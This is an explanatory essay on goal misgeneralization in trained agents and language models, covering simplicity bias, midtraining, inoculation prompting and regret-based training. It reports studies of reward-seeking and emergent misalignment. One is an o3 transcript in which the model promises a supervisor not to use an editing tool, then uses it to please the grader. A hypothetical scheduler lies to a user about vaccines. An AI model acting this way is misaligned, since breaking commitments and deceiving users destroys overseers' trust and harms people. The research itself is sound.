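The 57 numbers apply to only one kind of maze. The usual candidate for a more general law is that networks learn the simplest solution that works. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues informally that a simple goal may fix fewer of a network's weights, so more settings of the weights produce it. With three weights, for example, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to run into the plane. One commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions.

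Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, provide much firmer evidence. They studied networks that answer yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ ways of doing this. The team set the weights at random 100 million times and counted how often each function f appeared. Earlier research had found that its probability obeys a limit of roughly

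P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) measures how poorly the list of answers compresses, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore very unlikely, although the limit doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common.

Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary training roughly preserves the prior odds between functions that fit the training data, as Bayes' rule would. When they trained networks on half of the 128 strings, the function the networks learned most often was typically even simpler than the one they were trying to teach. One would expect this if a simple proxy can displace a more complex intended goal.

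The strength of the preference depends on the network. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using a different activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, and starting from larger weights. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that common designs favor simple functions even before training, and that this bias likewise depends on the activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for activation functions suited to each task. For image classification, it found functions similar to the standard ones. For several other kinds of task, it found functions that favored more complex solutions and worked better. When several image features could solve a task, the choice of activation function affected which features networks used.

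What counts as simple depends partly on how the input is represented. To a person, "yellow thing" and "line" are about equally simple. Many of the maze agents seem to have learned something like "bright in the green grid", which is simple only because of how the computer stores the picture. If the picture had one grid for hue and another for brightness, yellow would be a single number, and the agents might well have divided differently between yellow things and lines. Complexity measured on a list of yes-or-no answers also differs from the complexity of a goal, since a simple goal such as reaching the cheese can require a complicated policy.

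There is a good case that networks tend to avoid needlessly complex functions. This helps explain why nobody expects a CoinRun agent to pursue coins on some levels and flee from them on others. It is much less useful for predicting whether the agent will pursue the coin or the right-hand end of the level, or whether a network will rely on color or shape, unless one already knows what is simple for that network with that input.

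### A forecast for a population of agents

Knowing the bias lets us estimate the prior odds in Bayes' rule, which here reflect how often a given setup produces each kind of agent. Whether one kind predominates depends on the setup and on which choice the agents are given. Most of the first 100 maze agents made the same choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but they were divided when the line was green. Someone who had run only the red-line test might have concluded that the random seed hardly mattered.

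Even when almost all agents trained the same way turn out alike, one of them can still differ. An observer who had seen the other 511 agents trained on the white line would have been almost certain that Agent-439 did not prefer a white gem to a yellow line, and this reasonable prediction would have been wrong. If Agent-439 mastered its training levels like the others, its performance there would have given the observer no reason to predict anything else. Being right about 511 agents out of 512 is good enough for many purposes, but it is less reassuring if a developer trains a single agent and runs many copies of it, because all the copies share whatever that one run produced.

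Developers of the largest models can't measure the distribution by retraining hundreds of times, because each run costs too much. They could retrain smaller models instead and assume that the results carry over, but the grammar experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. Someone who had studied only the three-layer models would have expected larger ones to score around 70% too. Instead, the larger models split into two groups, one of which followed the wrong rule every time.

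## Ambiguous training data in language models

A CoinRun agent starts from random weights and learns only from the game. Developers of a large language model first pretrain it to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. Before fine-tuning begins, the model can already describe many goals that would fit the examples, including the one its developers probably have in mind. The argument about identical behavior might therefore seem to matter less for language models.

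An early result gave little support to that hope. In 2022, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, a computer asks the user for the unknown values and then gives the answer. All ten expressions had two unknowns, so the dialogues fit at least three rules: ask for whatever is unknown, ask exactly two questions, or ask at least one question before answering.

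With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions, which counts against the rule "ask exactly two questions". But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. Of the three rules, only "ask at least one question" fits all this behavior. Although the examples were ambiguous, the prompt as a whole was not, because it also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

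Gopher is long out of date, and in this test it learned the rule from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. More recent experiments fine-tune stronger models.

### A dispatcher with two possible motives

These experiments use the same design as the unicorn questions of Zhao and colleagues, in which two rules agree in training but differ in the test. This design comes from earlier studies of grammar by McCoy and colleagues. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also uses it. All 79 language models in that study mastered the ambiguous sentences, then split into two groups in the test, one following each rule.

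Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, applied the design to large pretrained models and controlled some of the text the models were trained on beforehand. In their fictional world, an AI dispatcher could follow either of two rules to assign trading voyages to crews. Under the Coin rule, it picks the crew with the lowest total price. Under the Charter rule, it ignores price, excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week, and then favors the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further tie-breakers.

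In one of the fine-tuning examples, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Of the five crews on offer, only Kest has a skill rating of at least 4. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins in total, while the next cheapest crew would cost 510. Kest is therefore the correct answer under both the Charter and the Coin rule. If the second crew had cost 300 coins instead, Kest would still have been correct under the Charter, but not under the Coin rule.

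Before fine-tuning, the team trained copies of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on invented memos, blog posts and manuals. One copy's documents described dispatchers that follow the Charter, and another's described dispatchers that maximize profit. Each copy was trained on 190 million tokens, or word fragments. Developers call this step alignment midtraining when it is meant to shape a model's later behavior. The team then gave both copies the same general instruction-following training and the same 8,192 ambiguous examples.

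On new voyages where the rules disagreed, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the second picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both copies had the same fine-tuning examples, so those examples cannot account for the difference. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents shifted the two copies' prior odds in opposite directions, and the ambiguous examples did not change those odds because their likelihood ratio was 1. Someone who knew which documents each copy had been trained on could have predicted its later choices fairly well.

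The effect depends on model size. The smallest model Baines and colleagues tested, with four billion parameters, behaved the same whatever text it was trained on. They also used only one random seed for most settings, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### How much a few clear examples change

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly the documents had fixed each copy's motive by replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the two rules disagreed and the answer followed the rule the copy had not read about. The Charter copy then followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the Coin copy picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

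Baines and colleagues call the first result surprising, given how much text the copy had read about the Charter, but it is less surprising under Bayes' rule. The other 8,028 examples favor neither rule, so only the 164 disputed examples change the odds. Suppose the documents left odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the Charter, and that a dispatcher picks the cheapest crew in one disputed case out of ten under the Charter and in nine out of ten under the Coin rule. Each disputed example in which the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew then divides the odds by nine, so four of them make the Coin rule more probable. On this view, the Coin copy's 46% is harder to explain. Possibly, 164 examples are too few to teach the Charter's many clauses to a model that has never read about them.

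The midtrained motive was more durable in another experiment, which used model spec midtraining. In this method, developed by Li and colleagues, a model is trained on documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how its models should behave. Baines and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, which then misbehaved in 6% of simulated agent tasks. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples were reversed to oppose the spec, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a copy without midtraining. With 20% reversed, it reached 67%, the same as for the ordinary model. The midtrained copy misbehaved less than the copy without midtraining at every share of reversed examples tested. Midtraining therefore weakened the effect of contrary examples but did not prevent a large rise in misbehavior.

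Li and colleagues also used fine-tuning data that fit two values. The examples express a liking for cream cheese, and the documents connect it either with affordability or with America. If midtraining decides which value a model takes from the examples, reading the documents should make more difference with the cream-cheese examples than without them. For a value T, such as support for affordable products, this means

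[T(documents, examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)] > 0

The second bracket matters because documents that praise America could by themselves make a model more pro-American. Baines and colleagues calculated this difference in their reproduction for six open models and both values. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed the reverse. The documents sometimes affected how a model generalized from the examples, but not reliably.

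### Rules that the examples never show

Baines and colleagues also used the Charter to test a different ambiguity. Seven of its clauses can decide which crew gets a voyage, and the documents had covered all seven. They fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the Charter, but in which only five of those clauses made a difference. "Follow these five clauses" and "follow the whole Charter" therefore fit the examples equally well.

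The models applied the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had read the documents. In cases that depended on the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time if it had read about the Charter and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the team replaced documents that worked through cases involving the two clauses with documents that only described the clauses.

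In each of these experiments, the models learned by imitating sample answers. Reading about the Charter had less effect when Gemma 4 26B was instead trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous voyages. It raised the model's rate of following the Charter by 34% when the later training was by imitation, but by only 8% when it was by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model mostly chose the cheapest crew whichever documents it had read.

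The voyages favored neither rule under either method, so prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 1 do not explain this result. The training method must have contributed its own inductive bias. One possible reason is that adding up prices takes fewer steps to earn the reward than checking a list of clauses, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior already earns reward. The team did not test this explanation.

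### Choosing what a model learns from its answers

Changing the documents a model is trained on beforehand is an expensive way to influence how it interprets ambiguous training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did so with one sentence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short math problems with sample answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on general questions too, although using them only for math problems would have fit the data perfectly.

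The researchers then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the answers as they were. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model normally used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction about Spanish was placed before the Spanish examples, the model reliably used French.

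Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the trait less surprising. An assistant that normally answers in English is unlikely to answer in Spanish without being told to, so examples without the instruction are evidence of a general habit of using Spanish. When the examples include the instruction, an assistant that merely follows instructions would give the same answers. Both explanations then fit the data about equally well, and the model defaults to English, which earlier training made more likely.

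One of their experiments supports this account by changing the earlier training. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations could then suppress a trait in later fine-tuning, but had no such effect on a model that had not learned the associations.

The same method affects how models resolve a more worrying ambiguity. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the models partly learned the broader behavior. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. The models still learned to write insecure code, but when tested without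 that sentence, they gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often contains a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded instruction with no mention of errors did not.

But this does not show that the models had settled on the narrow reading. A test prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although it mentioned no malice and had not appeared in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post covering seven such setups, warns that researchers can misread such results when training and test prompts differ. A model may learn to show a trait only when the prompt resembles its training prompts, so removing the instruction would hide the trait for a reason that has little to do with the instruction's meaning.

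Extra examples can also favor the narrow reading. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four ways of preventing broad misalignment while a model learns a narrow task. The best overall was to mix in ordinary instruction-following examples, selected by how much their likelihood differs between an aligned model and a misaligned one. Examples with a likelihood ratio far from 1 help distinguish between the readings that fit the narrow data.

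### Which motivations reward can select for

Developers of current models usually have more than two candidate goals to compare. AI safety researchers compare them using a framework called the behavioral selection model. It treats a system's decisions as the result of many patterns of computation in the network, which gain or lose influence as training rewards or penalizes the behavior they produce. In this framework, a motivation to seek X is a pattern that favors actions the system expects to lead to X. Like the earlier definitions of a goal, this definition is only a way of predicting behavior.

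The framework uses a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose a coding system earns reward for every test its program passes, plus a score from a second model that rates the program's quality. The system's actions affect the test results and the score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which motivations keep their influence after training. One can then place a motivation on the diagram and estimate how much reward a system would earn by pursuing it competently.

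Three broad kinds of motivation would earn the maximum in this example:

- Seeking reward itself, or something very close to it.
- Seeking some distant outcome that the system can bring about only if it keeps its influence after training, so that it pursues reward as a means.
- A patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the judge in another, whose combined effect is to earn full reward.

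Training reward cannot distinguish these three, because all lead to the same rewarded behavior. They could lead to very different behavior later, when the system has other ways to bring about its distant outcome or meets a situation the patchwork does not cover.

The framework can separate some motivations. If a few of the tests are wrong, a system whose goal is to write correct programs will fail them and get less reward than one whose goal is to pass tests. A flawed reward like this favors the proxy in cases where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, so training on any level that separated the coin from the right-hand end would have favored pursuing the coin.

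The framework combines selection by reward with everything that makes a motivation more or less likely before reward has any effect, such as pretraining and any preference for simple or quickly computed solutions. These two parts correspond loosely to the likelihood ratio and the prior odds. Training can produce a motivation that earns slightly less than full reward if pretraining strongly favors it, especially because training seldom reaches the maximum reward and a system may never try some of the behavior that would earn more.

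This makes the framework more useful for listing candidate motivations than for choosing among them. It is also of little use if motivations depend heavily on the order of events in training. For example, a system penalized early for one way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

### A test for reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have since tested one of these candidates directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they compared doing what the developer intends with doing what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. As long as it rewards what the developer intends, both goals lead to the same behavior.

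The researchers separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what a model believed about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and the leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

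The team had to change both beliefs together. In early trials it had changed only one, but a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Documents that give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences rule out this explanation.

The team tried the method on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its programming task without breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

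| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. The difference also grew in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, increased over the training run, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

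To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. The researchers also examined whether later copies of o3 had absorbed the invented documents better than early ones, but found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted well for the trend.

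### Knowing what the designers meant

Many people hope that language models will avoid the CoinRun agent's mistakes because their training text includes so many descriptions of what people want. The CoinRun agent had seen only platforms and monsters, so it had no way to learn that people put coins in games to be collected. When a language model's training examples fit more than one goal, it might draw on what it learned from that text to infer the intended one.

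*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The models evidently learned something broader than how to handle the training scenarios. But their scores could have improved either because they acquired the traits or because they became better at recognizing what graders look for. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do very well on alignment tests.

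A model that generalizes broadly from its training examples can also learn something nobody intended. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. These models also became more misaligned on unrelated questions, while models fine-tuned on popular tastes did not.

Not everything in pretraining favors the intended goal. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that internet text includes many discussions and stories of AI systems turning against people, which could shape how models expect AI systems to behave. Developers can add better documents, but according to Baines and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's results, the effects of such documents tend to disappear during later reasoning training.

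A model can state what its designers want without acting on it. In the dispatch experiment, the Charter copy trained on 164 contrary examples usually chose against the Charter, yet in conversation it recited and endorsed the Charter about as often as the copy that still followed it. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, another model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word while narrowing down the crews, then picked the cheapest one. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them.

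One transcript from the late copy of o3 is less ambiguous; Højmark and colleagues chose it as an especially clear case. The model recalled that OpenAI's leadership would count a broken commitment as a failure even if the task got done. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests, promised not to use the editing tool, and used it anyway. The model had already identified what the leadership wanted, so more knowledge of human intentions would not have changed its decision.

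## Whether more varied training removes the ambiguity

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, each with its own arrangement of platforms, gaps and monsters, and it still ran past the coin when they moved it. Every training level had the coin at the right-hand end, so however much the levels differed in other ways, they rewarded getting the coin and reaching the end equally. This kind of variety may even be a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Varied obstacles gave the CoinRun agent the skill to cross new levels in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and would probably fail on any new level, wherever the coin was.

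A different kind of variety makes the two goals require different behavior. On a level with the coin in the middle, an agent earns the reward by going to the coin and may miss it by running right. How well such levels remove the ambiguity depends on how common they are and how much reward the agent loses in each by pursuing the proxy.

### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of levels for each agent, and tested them on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post, describes the same experiment, and a commenter there read the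 graph as showing that 2% cut these failures to about a third.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. At about 100 steps per play, an agent would have met a moved coin some 40,000 times during training, but missing those coins would have reduced its reward only slightly. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that had never trained with moved coins failed to get them 41% of the time. If 2% of the coins move, such an agent loses only about 0.8% of the available reward. A loss of roughly that size was still enough for training to remove most of the failure.

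The commenter also asked why agents died or got stuck more often as more coins were moved. They suggested that an agent trained with a few moved coins might learn that running right is not enough before it becomes competent at anything harder. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coins moved. Their agent trained with every coin at the end of the level scored almost the same in tests whether or not it could see the coin, so it seems to have collected coins by accident. By contrast, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so seeing the coin had some effect on it. Shah and colleagues then trained agents with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. These agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where no coin had appeared during training. The result is averaged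 over 10 random seeds, with 1,000 test plays each.

This is encouraging, because a fairly small change to training fixed behavior over a much wider range. Agents in the maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

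The number of mazes with moved cheese can't explain the difference. In a region of 5 by 5 squares, the cheese is off the corner square far more than 2% of the time. But a mouse that goes to the top right and then looks for the cheese takes only a few extra steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999 each extra step reduces the reward by about 0.1%. Training with a small region therefore discourages stopping in the corner but has almost no effect on the policy of searching near it.

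The network also receives a different kind of image in each game. CoinRun's image scrolls with the character, so a coin just ahead looks much the same whether it is 30% or 80% of the way along the level. The maze image shows the whole maze, so cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the image where there was never any during training. This difference may explain why training with a few moved coins generalized so well, though neither team tested that.

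### Longer episodes

Longer episodes can also make training more varied. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, and it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. They trained another on 100-step episodes, using the same 14-by-14 grid and the same starting set of five monsters, five shields and five apples. In 200-step tests, this agent behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random.

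The agent created a level without monsters by destroying them all with time to spare, so no one had to design one. The longer episodes gave it a chance to learn what to do next. The variety of situations an agent encounters can thus depend on how well it plays, which makes it harder to judge from the starting layout alone whether training covers enough of them.

### When distinguishing levels are too rare

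Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare levels helps explain why some of these changes worked better than others. As before, α is the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and ε is the shortfall in average return that training allows. If α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in levels that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1, the highest possible return, in each level that does, so its average shortfall is at most α.

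Raising α above ε does not by itself make training safe. If a policy that pursues the proxy loses L in each distinguishing level, its average shortfall is αL, and training can still select it when αL ≤ ε. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that fetches the cheese by way of the corner would lose only about 0.004 on average, even if every training maze had that layout. Designers therefore need levels in which pursuing the proxy causes a large loss, and the small cheese region supplied few of them.

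Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common distinguishing levels had to be in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. Two were their versions of the cheese-in-the-corner game and Keys and Chests. In the third, Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and reaching the dish is the proxy goal. They varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten and also tried 0 and 100%. Domain randomization, the ordinary training method, draws fresh levels from this fixed mixture and trains on whatever it draws.

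With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was moved in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in Cheese on a Dish, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

Inductive bias affects how much variety is enough. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes a stack of grids that mark where things are. The researchers marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones, which made the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish grid made ordinary training significantly more likely to fail, although the levels and the reward stayed the same.

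Longer training also helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still helped less than 200 million steps of most of the alternative methods.

### Judging a policy by its worst level

Those alternatives look for the levels where the agent does worst. Low return alone doesn't identify these levels, because every policy scores zero in an impossible level, such as a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels chosen for low return, impossible mazes made up about 80% of those selected for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of mazes from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

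Regret, the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return, avoids this problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in levels that are too easy, because the agent already succeeds, and in impossible levels, because even the best policy fails. Regret is high where success is possible but the agent falls short, as when the mouse ignores reachable cheese in a maze.

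Minimax regret training aims for a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Write V(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ, and V*(θ) for the best return that any policy could get there. The aim is then

min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum on this measure also comes within ε of the best average return on any later mixture of levels drawn from the range considered in training. Because the agent can see the whole level, one policy could play every level perfectly and have no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so its average regret over any mixture is also at most ε.

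This theorem does not involve the share α. The corner-seeking mouse that lost 0.81 in a maze with moved cheese has a largest regret of at least 0.81, however rare such mazes are. It therefore fails this test even when its average loss is negligible.

The theorem guarantees a level of return, so a proxy that lowers return by less than ε can survive. With ε at 0.01, the mouse that detours through the corner and lowers its return by 0.004 would satisfy the guarantee.

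The guarantee also weakens when an agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is behind the left-hand door in one and the right-hand door in the other. An agent that gets one try will have a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. Because the minimax measure counts only the highest regret, a policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in levels where nothing is hidden scores no worse than one that plays those levels perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a looser bound for such cases and point to a refinement that keeps reducing regret in other levels once it can't be reduced further in the worst ones. CoinRun would need the looser bound, since its scrolling picture hides most of the level.

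### Searching for levels with high regret

In practice, a program can't examine every level, so it has to search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two search methods that other researchers had developed mainly to make agents learn faster and cope with harder levels. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It regularly draws new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent learns only from the stored levels.

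The other method, ACCEL, does the same but also copies stored levels with 12 small random changes, such as an added wall or a new starting square, and keeps the copies that produce high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese or altered the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make more distinguishing levels from those it had already found, but it couldn't turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

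Both methods require a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers sometimes calculated it exactly with a program that solves the maze, which is possible only in simple games. Otherwise they used the highest return the agent had earned in that level.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based versions learned to pursue the cheese when it had been moved in 1% of levels, while ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL with the exact calculation did best, and was robust in all three games at every positive share the team tried, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. Level replay with the estimated best return was the least robust overall. The methods worked by changing what the agent practiced on. In most settings, distinguishing levels made up a much larger share of the selected levels than of the original mixture.

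Some of the mice still had blind spots after more varied training. Across 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, these mice reliably did badly with the cheese in certain positions, although they did well with it elsewhere. A high average over random mazes can conceal such gaps.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its current average return there. It is informative only if the agent has done well in the level before, perhaps by luck, and luck seldom produces a high return in levels with ten keys and three chests.

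Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9, but the agent has never earned more than 1.9 and now averages 1.8. The true regret is 1.1, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the method will probably discard one of the levels the agent most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL was even more vulnerable to these errors than level replay because it has more freedom to change levels. ACCEL did well in the same game with exact regret, so the estimate caused its poor results.

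The problem is worst where the proxy is strongest. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, its highest return there is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, just as it would be in a maze with no route to the cheese.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. Its method instead selects levels by learnability, favoring those that an agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This may not help much against a well-entrenched proxy, since the method would not favor levels where the agent never gets the reward.

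*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to estimate regret more accurately. It treats training as a game between a student, which learns to play, and a teacher, which picks levels where the student's regret is high. If the two reach an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student must be able to solve every solvable level. The experiments in Keys and Chests show that an actual training run can be far from that equilibrium.

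### What designers still have to supply

Minimax regret is attractive mainly because designers don't have to know the proxy in advance or identify the levels that expose it, but they must still make such levels available and reward the agent correctly in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions, and expect simulators and learned models of the world to provide a wide range of situations.

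If the goals produce the same behavior on every available level, no method of selecting levels can separate them. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that many training strategies may produce goal misgeneralization when the training environment is ambiguous between goals.

The limit still applies when ACCEL generates new levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's random changes put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. But those changes could move the cheese only because someone had written a program in which the cheese has a movable position. If the program could have moved only walls and the mouse's starting square, ACCEL could have run indefinitely without finding a maze that separated the cheese from the corner.

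The second assumption is easy to satisfy in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is harder to satisfy for a system that writes software or gives advice, because its reward may come from imperfect tests or fallible judges. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward is liable to be wrong in unusual cases, and distinguishing levels are often unusual.

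A search for high regret could then do harm by selecting tasks where the goals disagree and the reward favors the wrong one. For example, if a few programming tasks come with faulty tests, a system that aims to write correct programs has high measured regret on them. The method would select these tasks repeatedly, and each round of training would push the system toward passing tests at the expense of correctness.

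### Features that never varied

Each change to training removes only the proxies that earn less reward because of it. Moving the coin works against "go right", but "go to the round yellow thing" still earns as much reward as before if every coin is round and yellow and nothing else is. Designers could work against that proxy by varying the coin's color and putting other yellow objects in the levels, but they would first have to think of the proxy.

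A relevant feature can easily stay fixed even when training varies, as it did for the agent that followed its partner to the colored spheres. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the order and continue alone. But whenever the partner was present, it visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent had no practice in deciding whether to trust a partner.

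When its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order (Shah and colleagues call this partner an anti-expert), the agent did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Nobody had designed the training to produce this failure; the agent came from an earlier project on learning by imitation. Its developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which would probably fix the problem with bad partners. This remedy is easy to think of once someone has identified the partner's reliability as the feature that mattered.

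Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" fit her requests equally well. Training on more friends, cuisines and times of day would have left the two goals in agreement. When the pandemic begins, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant by giving her false information about vaccines. The assistant may know what she wants and still do something else, as the copy of o3 did after recalling what OpenAI's leadership wanted.

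The scheduler is hypothetical, and a present-day assistant could probably handle a request for a video call. But many other features of the world also stay fixed while a system trains. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war, the low price of clean water in rich countries and the continued use of ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. Most such features are probably harmless. Shah and colleagues hoped that someone would measure what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization when they change, because most of their own examples were chosen to display the failure and so provide little evidence of how common it is.

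More varied data can also introduce a proxy. Shah and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that was more likely to report the disease in images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. Using images from several hospitals instead of one adds variety, but if pneumonia is more common at some of them, signs of which hospital took the image can help predict the diagnosis. To avoid this, designers would have to balance the data so that knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the disease.

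Even when designers vary every relevant feature, some combinations of features can remain rare. Suppose a policy fetches the coin except when ten particular features of the level occur together, and each feature is independently present in half of all levels. That combination occurs in one level out of 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and a combination of 20 features occurs in about one in a million. As the number of features grows, the average loss from such an exception soon falls below any realistic ε. But training tends not to produce needlessly complex functions, so an exception this elaborate is unlikely unless something in training favors it. A preference that depends on one or two features is more plausible, and varying those features independently would expose it fairly often.

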